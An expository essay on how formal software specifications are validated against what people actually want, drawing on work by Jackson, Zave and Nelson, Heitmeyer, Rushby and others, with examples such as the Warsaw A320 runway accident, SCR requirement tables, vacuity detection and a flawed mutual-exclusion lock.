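# Validating that a formal specification captures what people actually want

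## What does it mean for a formal specification to be right?

A formal specification states, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, what a program or system must do. Engineers use it mainly to prove, when they can, that a program satisfies it on every possible input. Testing cannot establish this, because tests cover only finitely many inputs. But the proof does not show that the specification is what anyone wanted. If the specification requires the wrong behavior, a program proved to satisfy it will always behave wrongly in the cases where that requirement applies.

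The simplest specifications concern a program that takes an input, runs and stops. *Specification Construction Using Behaviors, Equivalences, and SMT Solvers* (Attie, Zaraket and colleagues, 2013) defines such a specification as a pair of logical formulas, a precondition P that restricts the input and a postcondition Q that relates the output to the input. A behaviour is one input paired with one output, and it satisfies the specification when P(input) ⇒ Q(input, output), meaning that the postcondition holds or the precondition does not. For a program that looks up a number in a list, the precondition might be that the list is in ascending order, and the postcondition that the program returns the number's position, or −1 if the number is absent. On an unsorted list the precondition is false, so every output satisfies the specification. Attie and colleagues call these the "don't care" behaviours.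 If a user expects an error message for an unsorted list, the specification fails to capture what they want, and proving that the program meets it will not reveal the omission.

Many systems, such as lift controllers and web servers, never stop. A specifier (the person, team or AI system that writes a specification and answers for its meaning) describes the states such a system can be in and the steps between them. A run is a sequence of states, called a trace. A temporal property is a condition on whole traces, built from words such as "always" and "eventually". Zave and Nelson's *Validation of Formal Models* gives two examples for a pair of programs that share a resource through a lock: it is always true that at most one program is using the resource, and a program that is waiting for the resource eventually gets it. The first property alone would be a poor specification, because a lock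 that never granted access would satisfy it.

Verification checks that a program or design satisfies its specification, while validation checks that the specification captures what people want and describes the world correctly. In *A Case for Specification Validation*, Heimdahl treats validation as the question of whether a correctly built system will be "safe and effective for its intended use".

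### Two ways to remove duplicates

A specification can be precise and still wrong, even for a very small program. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) considers the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". Someone who asks for this might want to keep one copy of each number, which turns [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,2,3,4], or to remove every copy of any number that repeats, which gives [1,3,4].

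Both wishes have exact postconditions. For the person who wants one copy of each:

- a number is in the result if and only if it is in the input;
- no number occurs twice in the result.

For the person who wants repeated numbers gone, Lahiri writes two assertions in the programming language Python, which amount to this:

- every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input;
- every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result.

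Either postcondition is easy to satisfy with a single line of Python. The line `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which Lahiri gives as a language model's typical answer to this request, keeps one copy of each number. A different line keeps only the numbers that occur once. Each program provably satisfies its own postcondition and fails the other on [1,2,3,2,4], so logic alone gives no reason to prefer either postcondition.

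Lahiri's assertions also have a gap. The list [1,1,3,4] passes both, because 1, 3 and 4 each occur once in the input and all three are in the result. A program could therefore return a list with a duplicate and still satisfy a specification for removing duplicates. The postcondition for keeping one copy has a milder gap, because it accepts [4,3,2,1] when a user may well have expected the original order. These are faults only if somebody wanted something different. Lahiri concludes that the user is a specification's only oracle, meaning the only source that can settle whether a given behaviour is the wanted one.

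### The system and the world around it

When a program works on a list of integers, the user's wish concerns only its output. Most systems serve a purpose outside the computer, so the specifier can be wrong about the world as well as about what the user wants. The standard way to separate these two kinds of error comes from the software requirements researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave. Zave says they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood some basic issues better, and their work led to a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering".

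The framework starts from the domain, the part of the world, physical or digital, in which the system is to make a difference. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as its running example. The domain includes the shaft, the motor, the buttons, the doors and the passengers, and the system is the computer that controls the lift. The interface between them consists of the events and states they share, such as the motor switch going on or a floor sensor being on. The position of the car and the departure of a passenger who has tired of waiting are not at the interface, because the controller has no direct access to them.

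The framework then sorts every statement in a formal model into one of three kinds:

- Requirements (R) are statements of how the domain should behave once the system is in place. When someone presses a button, the lift should come to that floor.
- Domain knowledge (D) consists of statements of how the domain behaves by itself, whatever the computer does. Jackson writes E, for environment, where Zave and Nelson write D.
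- The specification (S) states how the system must behave at its interface with the domain.

Customers care about the requirement R, but programmers can only build to the specification S, so the domain properties D are needed to show that meeting S achieves R. In Jackson's lift example, D includes three exact properties. If the motor is on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it. When the motor goes off, a rising car travels a further 8 inches and halts. Suppose S requires the controller to set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait for the sensor at the wanted floor to come on, and then switch the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car then coasts 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch short of level. S does not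 refer to the car's position. If brake wear lengthened the coasting distance to 12 inches, the controller would still satisfy S, but the car would stop nearly four inches too high.

Zave and Nelson require that D and S in such a model be consistent and that together they imply R. If D and S contradicted each other, the system could not work as specified, and R would follow trivially, because contradictory premises imply every statement. Jackson adds that R must follow from D and S with no further knowledge of the environment. If the argument needs another fact about lifts, that fact should be written into D, where someone who knows lifts can dispute it.

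Some requirements cannot be satisfied by any specification. Suppose the customer wants the lift controller to cancel a passenger's request when that passenger gets out early. This is easy to write formally, but ordinary lift equipment cannot detect which passenger pressed a button or which one left, so no behaviour at the interface could satisfy the requirement, and the customer would have to change the lift.

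Authors differ on whether proving that R follows from D and S counts as verification or validation. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, counts it as verification, since a machine could check it if the statements were precise enough. Easterbrook limits validation to checking whether the analysts found and understood all the relevant requirements and domain properties. Zave and Nelson treat the proof as one use of automated reasoning in validation. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since on either view a proof can show that R follows from D and S but not that R and D are the right ones.

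People disagree more about how cleanly S divides the work. In 1997 Jackson held that a specification lets programmers reason about software without mentioning the environment or the customer's requirement. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had wanted the same thing. He called the specification a "firewall" between the "correctness problem", which is a matter of manipulating symbols, and the "pleasantness problem" of whether a system that meets the specification is the one we would like to have. Jackson's later essay *Engineering and Software Engineering* quotes Dijkstra's proposal and rejects it. Even a programmer printing the first thousand primes has to know what a prime is, so the specification depends on knowledge it does not contain. For systems that control physical equipment, the essay calls a clean separation "simply impossible", because software and equipment act on each other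 at every level. This is a strong objection to having programmers never look past the specification, but a weaker objection to the logical framework. Engineers may have to repeatedly revise D and S together, but once they have written both down, whether R follows from them is still a question of logic.

### What a model means

The rules of a formal language completely determine the semantics of a model written in it. Zave and Nelson explain that for a model of states and steps, the semantics is a set of traces. They distinguish this from the model's meaning, which also includes how the model corresponds to the real world. Someone can know exactly which traces a model allows and still be unable to say whether it is accurate, because they don't know what its terms refer to.

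Designations supply part of what is missing. A designation is a plain-language rule for recognising what a formal term refers to in the world. For example, Jackson designates the term Mother(x, y) with the rule "x is the genetic mother of y". If the rule were "x is the mother of y", readers could not tell whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count, and "natural mother" would leave the status of surrogate mothers unclear. Jackson concedes that no such rule is perfect, because things in the world lack sharp boundaries, but it has to be good enough for as long as the system is in use. Some everyday words make poor formal terms. In an airline system, "flight" is a poor choice because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same one. Jackson would designate take-offs and landings, which people can recognise reliably, and define other terms from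 those.

A missing designation can have serious consequences. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, an indicator on the control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. In Jackson's formalisation of the requirement, the indicator for a valve shows "shut" if and only if the valve is shut. The indicator actually tracked the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve. The formula was therefore true of the plant if "shut" meant that the magnet was in its shut setting, but false if it meant that the valve was closed. The formula and its semantics are the same in both cases. Jackson thinks the mistake was easy to make without a clear designation for "shut".

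The other part of meaning, which Zave and Nelson consider even more important, is what makes each constraint true. Domain knowledge is true because of how the world works, while a specification is true because the program will enforce it. For example, the formula "the sensor is on when the car is near the floor" is, as domain knowledge, a claim about hardware that someone should check. In the specification, the same formula would require the software to make it true, which the software cannot do. Zave and Nelson report that most of the invalid models they have seen were invalid because they described the domain incorrectly or inadequately.

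### The Warsaw landing

Easterbrook retells an example of Jackson's in which the proof is sound and the domain knowledge is not. After landing, a jet can redirect the thrust of its engines forwards in order to slow down. In the air this is extremely dangerous, so the control software has to prevent it. The software cannot sense directly that the aircraft is on the runway, but it can read sensors that send pulses as the wheels turn. Easterbrook's statements come to this:

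- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
- D1: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- D2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

If the aircraft is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning (D2), so the sensors are sending pulses (D1) and reverse thrust is available (S). If it is not moving on the runway, the wheels are not turning, so the sensors send no pulses and reverse thrust is unavailable. R therefore holds in both cases, and a proof checker would accept the argument.

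D2, however, is false. On a flooded runway, a tyre can ride up on a film of water and slide without turning, which pilots call aquaplaning. The aircraft is then moving on the runway with its wheels still, so the sensors send no pulses and the software withholds reverse thrust, as S requires. A verifier would find no bug, because the program satisfies S. The proof of R is also still valid, because it only established that R is true *if* D1, D2 and S are, and that conditional is correct even on the wet runway, where R fails.

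Easterbrook ties the example to a real accident. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the right main wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left ones followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The aircraft's logic released the thrust reversers and the ground spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft) only after the left wheels touched down. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots, struck an embankment and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died.

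The real A320 logic differed from the textbook example in that the reversers required the shock absorbers of both main landing gears to be compressed, with a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. Wheel speed played no part in releasing the reversers, though it was an alternative condition for the spoilers and the wheel brakes depended on it. The domain assumption behind the reversers was therefore closer to "both shock absorbers are compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the runway". That was also false at Warsaw, because the pilot had banked right against the crosswind and landed on one leg, and the high speed kept enough lift on the wings to hold the weight off the other. If shock absorbers replace wheel pulses in S and D, the proof still goes through, but with a different false premise. Aquaplaning, which the Commission thought had probably begun at the start of the landing run,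 also made the braking less effective.

The accident is better evidence that such an assumption can fail than of how much harm the failure did. The Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The crew had landed fast, with a tailwind well over the permitted 10 knots, when they could still have aborted the landing. The Commission listed the aircraft's design only among the factors that had affected their actions. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) reanalysed the report and found that its conclusions left out some fundamental causal factors described in its body, so the Commission's weighting of the causes is open to dispute.

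The requirement needs as much scrutiny as the domain knowledge. The crew could not override the lock, and the Commission recommended that Airbus look into letting pilots use spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the logic's output. R does not mention such an override, which a pilot running out of runway would want. The wording is also a problem. Easterbrook's version allows reverse thrust "only when the aircraft is moving on the runway" and adds that it must be unavailable the rest of the time. Taken literally, both parts forbid reverse thrust when the aircraft is not moving on the runway, and neither requires it to be available when the aircraft is. An aircraft that never offered reverse thrust would comply, and strictly, so did the one in the example. Readers take "only when" to mean "if and only if" because they know what reverse thrust is for.

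### Where the checking stops

One way to check a formal specification S is to write a second formal text S′, in a different style or from a different source, and prove that the two agree. This finds mistakes, but S′ also came from a person's informal idea, so it raises the same question of whether it is right, as would a third text S″. No proof can settle that question, so somebody eventually has to accept that a formal text expresses what they mean.

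Attie and colleagues call this end point the "primitive formalization step". Writing a specification means formalising ideas that begin as informal ones, so, they argue, there must be at least one step at which the user formalises an informal notion ad hoc. They designed their method to make that step small. The user first defines when two cases count as the same. For a sorting program, two lists count as the same if they have equal length and corresponding pairs of elements stand in the same order. The user also supplies some basic formulas as vocabulary. A tool then presents one sample behaviour from each class of equivalent cases, the user says whether it is correct, and an algorithm assembles the specification from the answers. The user still has to formalise informal notions when choosing what counts as the same and when judging each sample, and the method assumes that users can classify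 the samples reliably. Attie and colleagues acknowledge that only experience, not proof, can support their claim that this is easier than writing the specification directly.

Heimdahl describes a project with the avionics company Rockwell Collins and NASA in which two formal descriptions of a flight guidance system disagreed. Engineers built an executable model of the system by hand and translated its English requirements into more than 300 temporal properties. One uncontroversial requirement was that pressing a certain switch selects a mode called Heading Select, if that mode is not already selected. A model checker, which searches a model's possible states for violations, found two. Another event could arrive at the same moment and take priority, and the inactive half of the duplicated system ignored the switch. The engineers kept the model and rewrote the requirement because working flight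 guidance systems already handled both situations correctly, although no specification recorded this behavior. The model checker could show that the model and the requirement conflicted, but the engineers had to know from elsewhere which one to change. They ended up modifying nearly all of the original English requirements in this way.

In the Jackson/Zave framework, the primitive step lies in the designations, whose right-hand sides are ordinary language, and in the decision to accept R as the wish and D as the truth about the domain. Some of these informal judgments are more certain than others. Jackson points out that nobody doubts whether a particular key on a keyboard was hit, because engineers built the keyboard to leave no doubt, whereas people can argue at length over whether one car hit another. The regress shows only that someone has to take the last informal step without a proof.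 It doesn't settle whether that step must always draw on an unlimited stock of knowledge about users and the world.

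## What can be checked without knowing what a specification is for?

A tool can check the text of a specification for faults before anyone judges whether it captures what people want. Two requirements that contradict each other are a mistake whatever the system is for, and so is a formula that compares a pressure with a switch. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) calls the properties behind such checks "application-independent". A specifier can run the checks after every edit without consulting users.

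### Types and contradictions

In a type check, the specifier declares which values each variable can take, and the tool confirms that every expression compares and assigns only values of the right kind. A check for well-definedness confirms that each expression has a value wherever the specification uses it. For example, if a formula divides by the number of waiting passengers, the tool has to prove that this number cannot be zero at that point. Both checks mostly catch slips, such as misspelling a value or forgetting that a list can be empty.

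A specification is consistent if at least one behaviour satisfies it. A solver checks this by searching for such a behaviour, or for a trace if the system never stops. Zave and Nelson do this with one command in Alloy, a modelling language with an automatic analyser. The command searches for any trace that starts in the right state and takes only permitted steps, and they note beside it that one should exist. Alloy searches only up to a limited size, so failing to find a trace does not prove that the model contradicts itself.

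The specifier must check a precondition separately, because if it contradicts itself, every behaviour is a "don't care" behaviour and the solver will report the specification as consistent. In an example from Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, a page in the manual for a commercial program prover, a rule requires that x ≠ x and then asserts "false". The prover accepts the rule because no x meets the requirement, so the assertion is never checked. Real contradictions are usually harder to see because they arise from several conditions that each look reasonable.

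### Whether any system could comply

A consistent specification may still be impossible to meet, because a system controls its outputs but not its inputs. A specification is realisable if some system satisfies it whatever inputs the environment provides. Tools check this by modelling it as a game between the system and its environment. At each step the environment picks the inputs and the system then picks the outputs, and the system wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the specification. A strategy that wins against every sequence of inputs amounts to an implementation. If none exists, the specification is unrealisable.

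When the specification only restricts single steps, the algorithm for checking realisability is simple. It starts with all the states that break no rule, then repeatedly removes any state from which the environment can force the system out of the remaining set. The specification is realisable if, however the environment begins, the system can start in one of the remaining states. Conditions such as "eventually" need a more elaborate algorithm, and unrestricted temporal logic requires a very large amount of computation. Many tools therefore accept only a restricted form called GR(1), for which efficient algorithms exist. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021) defines a GR(1) specification as a set of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system, each of which concerns the initial state, a single step, or something that must happen infinitely often.

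Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, give the example of an arbiter, a component that decides which of two processes may use a shared resource. An outside signal shows whether the resource is open. The specification has three parts:

- φ1: whenever process 1 makes a request, it eventually gets a grant;
- φ2: whenever process 2 makes a request, it eventually gets a grant;
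- φ3: the arbiter issues no grant while the signal is off.

The three formulas are consistent because they are all true if the signal is always on and process 1 makes a request and gets a grant at every step. But they are unrealisable, because the environment can send one request and then keep the signal off forever. The arbiter must then break either φ3 by granting the request or φ1 by never granting it.

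A tool can explain the failure with a counterstrategy, which is a winning strategy for the environment, or with an unrealisable core. A core is a set of formulas that is unrealisable by itself but becomes realisable if any one of them is removed. A tool can find a core by deleting formulas one at a time and solving the game again after each deletion. The arbiter has two cores, {φ1, φ3} and {φ2, φ3}, and the specifier has to resolve both conflicts.

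The tool cannot choose the repair. The specifier might add an assumption that the signal comes on infinitely often, but someone who knows the resource has to confirm it. The alternative is to weaken φ1 and φ2. Kress-Gazit and Torfah propose a version of φ1 under which, from a request by process 1 until its grant, the signal must be off or process 2 must have the grant at every step. They describe this as requiring a grant as soon as the signal comes on, but the formula also permits an arbiter that grants process 2 for ever while process 1 waits with the signal on. The repaired specification is realisable, but it no longer protects process 1 from waiting indefinitely.

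The result also depends on the specifier's list of inputs. In the lift example, the equipment cannot detect that a particular passenger has got out. If the specifier lists "this passenger has left" as an input, the solver can find a winning strategy that relies on it, and the specification passes even though no real lift could meet it.

*Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2025 seminar where Shahar Maoz said that unrealisable specifications are common in synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from its specification. He added that very little research has studied how usable unrealisable cores are. At the same seminar, Alcino Cunha described a large user study of people learning to write specifications in Alloy. Of the hints tested, only precise error locations improved immediate performance, and none improved retention. This is mildly encouraging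 for cores, which are a kind of error location, but the learners were not working on realisability.

### Missing and overlapping cases

Engineers often specify control systems in tables, which have their own version of these checks. The SCR (Software Cost Reduction) method, which began with the requirements for the US Navy's A-7 attack aircraft, uses tables to define each output by the system's current mode and a set of conditions. Heitmeyer and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified nuclear safety system that injects coolant when water pressure is too low, unless an operator has overridden it:

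| Pressure | Injection is Off if | Injection is On if |
|---|---|---|
| High or Permitted | always | never |
| TooLow | overridden | not overridden |

Coverage requires at least one condition in every row to be true in any situation, so that no case is missing. Disjointness requires that no two conditions in a row can be true together, so that the table never gives two answers. If someone typed "overridden" in both cells of the bottom row, the table would fail both checks, because it would give no answer when the operator had not overridden the system and two answers when the operator had.

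The tool turns each requirement into a logical formula and tests whether the formula is true in all cases. The test can take time exponential in the formula's length, but the tool can check each row separately, and rows are short. It also checks that the system can reach every mode from the initial one and that no definition depends on itself.

Heitmeyer and colleagues tried their checker on a revised requirements document for the A-7's flight software. A team of computer scientists and a team of engineers who maintained the software had already reviewed the document carefully. In 36 condition tables with 98 rows, the checker flagged 19 errors. Seventeen were real, and all of them were missing cases. Nine arose because the tables did not cover the third value of one variable, and three because nobody had updated some of the tables when a list of steering phases grew from three values to four.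 Reviewers could easily miss such gaps because the possible values were listed elsewhere in the document or, in several cases, not listed at all.

The tool also checked three much larger tables, with 700 rows in total, which define how the software moves between modes. It reported 57 overlaps. In one of them, a single event could take the navigation system from its Inertial mode to either of two other modes. Checking both kinds of table took 245 seconds of computing time in total.

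The count of 17 is more reliable than the count of 57. The researchers examined the two false alarms among the condition tables by hand and found that the tool lacked a fact about how the settings of two input devices combine. They wrote that many of the 57 overlaps were "undoubtedly errors" but that a few probably were not, because some of the events might be impossible. The study did not measure whether any of the gaps or overlaps in the document would have affected the aircraft.

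It is still good evidence that a tool does this job better than people. A similar tool, applied to the requirements for TCAS II, a collision avoidance system for airliners, detected errors that an extensive manual review had missed. Manual checking is also expensive. Certifying the shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada cost more than $40 million, and *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005) puts the cost of inspecting its tables alone in the millions. David Parnas observed that the Darlington reviewers had put so much effort into checking simple properties that it distracted them from the harder questions about safety.

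### Properties that hold for a trivial reason

A specification can be consistent and realisable and still contain a property that holds only trivially. For example, the property "every request is eventually granted" is written in temporal logic as G(request → F grant), where G means "at every step" and F means "eventually". Suppose an engineer checks it on a model in which, by mistake, no request ever occurs. The implication is then true at every step, so the model checker reports success.

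Replacing a subformula exposes the problem:

1. The model checker confirms that G(request → F grant) is true of the model.
2. The tool replaces "F grant" with "false". The new formula, G(request → false), means that no request ever occurs.
3. The model checker confirms that this formula is true as well.

Because "false" is the strongest possible replacement for "F grant", the original property would have passed with anything in that position, so it is vacuous. In a model where requests do occur, the altered formula fails, and the counterexample is a trace containing a request. The original property holds on that trace, so a grant follows the request, and the engineer has a concrete case in which the property mattered.

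Vacuity is easy to overlook in a large specification. In the flight guidance project that Heimdahl describes, the engineers named complicated conditions, such as "When Lateral Mode Manually Selected", and often used them on the left of an implication. If one of these conditions had been contradictory, and so always false, proofs of every property that began with it would have succeeded without showing anything about the system. An automatic check helps because, as *Regular Vacuity* (2005) points out, it avoids the hidden false assumptions of the person doing the verifying.

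The best-known figures on vacuity come from IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, where Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh gave the first formal treatment of the problem. *Regular Vacuity* quotes their report that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that such passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. Both claims summarise several years of experience at one laboratory, so they are weaker evidence than a count from a defined sample. Samer and Veith (2007), in *On the Notion of Vacuous Truth*, cite the 20% figure differently, as the share of *successful* model-checking passes that are vacuous, and omit the restriction to first runs.

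The claim that a vacuous pass always indicates a problem has not held up. Shoham Ben-David, one of the four who made it, later wrote with other colleagues about vacuous passes that verifiers did not consider a problem, so *Temporal antecedent failure* (2007) proposed a narrower test. Roughly, it looks for a triggering event, or sequence of events, that never occurs. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues report in *Vacuity in practice* (2015) that this kind of vacuity does always indicate a problem in their experience, and that detecting it adds negligible running time.

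The broader test's result depends on how the property is written. Samer and Veith give the example "p is reachable", which is logically equivalent to "p is true now, or p is reachable after at least one more step". Whenever the longer version is true, one half is enough to make it true, so the tool can replace the other half with "false" and will always report vacuity. The test can also miss suspicious cases. Suppose a model satisfies "p is true infinitely often" only because p is true at every step, which makes the "infinitely often" part irrelevant. Replacing p with "false" still makes the property fail, so the tool reports nothing wrong.

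### Changing the specification or the design

Vacuity detection is one form of mutation, in which a tool makes a small change to the specification and looks for an effect. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (2008) applies the idea to projects that have a specification but no design yet to check it against, so the tool compares the changed specification with the original. Suppose a specification requires every request to be eventually granted, and also requires the grant signal to be on at every step. The tool can replace "request" with anything without changing the combined meaning. The first requirement is therefore redundant, and the specifier may have made the second one stronger than intended.

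To measure coverage, a tool changes the design, not the specification. It flips one output in one state and rechecks every property. If all the properties still hold, nothing in the specification constrains that output in that state, which may mean the specifier forgot a requirement.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah show how much a short specification can leave open. They drop the outside signal from the arbiter and require only that it never grants both processes access at once and that it eventually grants every request. One arbiter that meets this specification waits for requests and favours process 1 if both arrive together. It grants nothing at the start, but it could grant process 1 access then without violating the specification. Another arbiter alternates between the two processes forever, even if neither has made a request.

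To rule out unrequested grants, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest strengthening the formula to G(request ↔ F grant) for each process, so that a process is requesting if and only if it will eventually get a grant. This formula is unrealisable, although it sounds reasonable in English. If process 1 makes no request at the first step, it must never get a grant from then on, but if it then makes a request at the second step, it must eventually get one. A solver would reject the formula immediately, without knowing what the arbiter is for. A purely formal check can be very useful, even to experts, for catching slips like this one, where a formula differs from its English reading.

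### Do the checks reject only what nobody could want?

A specifier can treat a contradiction as an error, because no behaviour satisfies it and so nobody could want it. An unrealisable specification may still describe what people want. For example, they may well want every request granted, and an arbiter might manage that in every environment that actually occurs. The check shows only that nobody can build a system that guarantees it under the assumptions as written.

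A table that gives more than one answer for a case, or none, is not necessarily wrong. Heitmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that nondeterminism is not always an error and that requiring a single answer can make a specification too strict. They still require determinism in their initial model because deterministic systems are much easier to specify, debug and analyse. A missing case may also be harmless, either because it cannot arise or because any output would do.

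A specification can pass all of these checks and still be badly wrong. If "On" and "Off" were swapped in the safety system's table, the types would still be correct, each row would still cover every case exactly once, and every condition would still affect the output. But the system would pump coolant into the reactor at normal pressure and stop when the pressure fell too low, unless an operator intervened. The two tables have the same logical form and differ only in which value has which name, so they must both pass or both fail any check that ignores what the names refer to, even though at most one table can be right.

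Vacuity is the hardest case because a vacuity warning doesn't always indicate a mistake. When no request occurs in a model, the engineer needs to know whether requests should occur in the situation the model describes. Their absence is almost certainly a mistake in a model of the arbiter in service, but it may be correct in a model of the start-up phase, before either process is running. If the property is "every fault is eventually reported", a design in which no fault ever occurs may be what the engineer wants.

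The tool would also flag the alternating arbiter, which satisfies "every request is eventually granted" even if the tool replaces "request" with "true". Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Fixed-time traffic lights also give each road its turn whether or not a car is waiting, which is reasonable at a busy junction. The same design would be poor if each unused grant kept an expensive machine idle.

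Samer and Veith conclude that no formal definition can determine whether a vacuous specification is adequate, because judging adequacy takes domain knowledge. They propose that the tool report a "vacuity ground", a simpler fact that is true of the model and implies the property, such as "no request ever occurs". The engineer then decides whether that fact is acceptable. For the missing requests, the engineer may need only one fact about the domain, which someone could have written down in advance. For the alternating arbiter, the engineer has to know what the grants are for and how much a wasted grant matters.

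## What do running a specification and proving things about it reveal?

Someone who knows what a system is for can ask more specific questions about its specification than a purely formal check covers. They can look at some of the behaviours the specification allows and decide whether each is acceptable, or write down a statement that ought to follow from the specification and try to prove it. A tool handles most of both tasks, but a person has to choose what to check and judge the result.

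### Running a specification

Animation means running or stepping through a specification to see the behaviours it allows. The specification does not have to be a program. Where it leaves a choice open, an animation tool can offer the options to the user.

ProB, a widely used animator and model checker, lets users step through models written in Event-B. An Event-B model has variables, an invariant that they must always satisfy, and events that change them. Each event has a guard, a condition that must be true for the event to happen. ProB shows the current state and lists the events whose guards are true. The user picks one, and ProB computes the next state.

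Stock, Mashkoor and Egyed (2023), in *Validation-Driven Development*, give a model small enough to step through by hand. It is the first draft of a landing schedule for an airport, and one requirement is that planes can join the landing sequence. The model has a single variable, the set of scheduled planes, which starts empty. Its one update event replaces that set with any other set of planes. A session might go as follows:

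1. The schedule is empty, and the user updates it to {A}.
2. The user updates it to {A, B}. A plane has joined the sequence, as the requirement demands.
3. Among the next options is the empty set. The user picks it, and both planes disappear from the schedule.

The last step breaks no rule in the model. Planes leave a schedule when they land, but an air traffic controller would not want two of them to disappear from it during their approach. The specifier has to decide whether to forbid this now or leave it to a more detailed version of the model.

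With the Alloy Analyzer, the user starts by writing a formula that describes a scenario, such as "at some point both programs are waiting". The tool then searches for a trace that fits both the model and the formula. If it finds one, it draws it for the user to inspect. If it finds none, either the model forbids the scenario or the search was too small.

The model checker for TLA+, a language for designing concurrent systems, looks for behaviours that violate a stated property. A user who wants to see a scenario therefore states that it never happens. For example, they ask the tool to check that two programs are never waiting at once, and if that is false, the tool returns a counterexample in which both are waiting.

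Not every specification can run. *Validation Obligations* (Mashkoor, Leuschel and Egyed, 2021) explains that tools for translating a model into a program accept only restricted models, without open choices or sets. Animators accept more models. When animation also fails, users can write their own code for the parts the tool cannot execute, but the result may not show every behaviour the specification allows.

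Specifiers could avoid these problems by writing only specifications that a computer can execute. Rushby (1993) warns in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems* that this can make a specification more like a program. An executable specification of sorting, for example, has to give a particular sorting algorithm rather than just require the output to be an ordered rearrangement of the input.

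### Challenging a specification

A sanity property is a statement that should follow from a correct specification, which the specifier proves or refutes as a check. Rushby calls this "challenging" the specification. One of Rushby's challenges to a specification of sorting is that sorting a list twice should give the same result as sorting it once:

sort(sort(x)) = sort(x)

Some early specifications of sorting required the output to be in order but omitted the requirement that it contain the same items as the input. A program could meet such a specification while turning [2,1] into [1,2] and [1,2] into [7], so sorting [2,1] twice would give a different result from sorting it once. The specifier therefore cannot prove that sorting twice always gives the same result as sorting once, and the failed proof points to the missing condition.

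The proof can fail even after the specifier adds that condition. Suppose a program sorts people by age, and Ann and Bob are both 30. The specification allows either order, so a second sort might swap them. Rushby notes that working out why the proof fails leads to the idea of a stable sort, which keeps items of equal rank in their original order. The failed proof has exposed a decision nobody had made, rather than a mistake, and the specifier can now decide whether the application needs a stable sort.

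Adding the equation to the faulty specification as a requirement would not have helped, because a program that always returns the empty list satisfies the equation and its output is always in order. The specifier learns what is missing by working out why the proof fails.

Rushby also suggests challenging a specification with possible implementations. A simple sorting algorithm should satisfy a specification of sorting, and if it doesn't, the specification is too strict. Negative tests catch specifications that are too weak. For example, a stopped clock should not satisfy the definition of a "good clock" in a protocol for synchronising clocks.

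Rushby thinks a challenge may reveal more than running test cases because a proof covers all inputs, but that specifiers should use both. In *The Validation of Formal Specifications of Requirements*, McCluskey, Porteous and colleagues (1996) argue that a proof may not answer the user's question. Users ask their questions informally, so an expert in theorem proving has to restate them in logic, and nobody can prove that the formal question is the one the user asked. They add that constructing proofs is slow and expensive, and that searching for counterexamples may be better.

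### A lock that passed verification

Zave and Nelson used scenarios and sanity properties on a model that had already passed verification. Their example is a lock that two programs use to share a resource, and it follows a lecture in which Maurice Herlihy develops the lock in three versions. They treat the two programs as the domain and the lock as the system. Zave and Nelson knew from the lecture that the first two versions were flawed, but they report that they made all the modelling errors themselves.

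Each program is either using the resource, waiting for it or doing neither. The first version of the lock has a flag for each program, which goes up when the program requests the lock and comes down when it has finished with the resource. The lock grants a request when the requesting program's flag is the only one up. The model requires mutual exclusion (at most one program uses the resource), absence of starvation (a waiting program eventually gets it) and absence of deadlock (some action is always possible).

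The Alloy Analyzer found that the model had traces, as it should, and verified all three requirements.

Zave and Nelson then began to validate the model. They expected each program to have only one possible action at a time, but the tool found a state in which the same program could both receive the lock and release it. The model did not record whether the program's own code or the lock's code was running, so they added that information.

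Next they asked the tool for scenarios. It found a trace in which both programs request the lock at some point, but when they asked for contention, with both programs waiting at once, it found none. That was unrealistic, because the two programs run independently and can make requests at almost the same time.

The explanation becomes clear from following the lock through such a case:

1. Program A requests the lock, and its flag goes up.
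2. Before the lock responds, program B requests it too, and B's flag goes up.
3. Neither flag is now the only one up, so the lock cannot grant either request.
4. Neither program can make another request, because both are waiting, and neither can release a lock it does not have.

No action is possible, so the system is deadlocked. But the model defined a trace as a starting state followed by an action at every step, forever. A run that gets stuck did not count as a trace, so the tool never checked one, and the successful proofs covered only runs that never got stuck. The consistency check could not reveal this, because the model still had plenty of traces.

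Zave and Nelson added a "do nothing" step that could happen only when no other action could. A deadlocked run could now continue forever by doing nothing, so it counted as a trace. The tool could then produce traces with contention, and it no longer verified the absence of deadlock or starvation, which was correct because the first version of the lock can deadlock.

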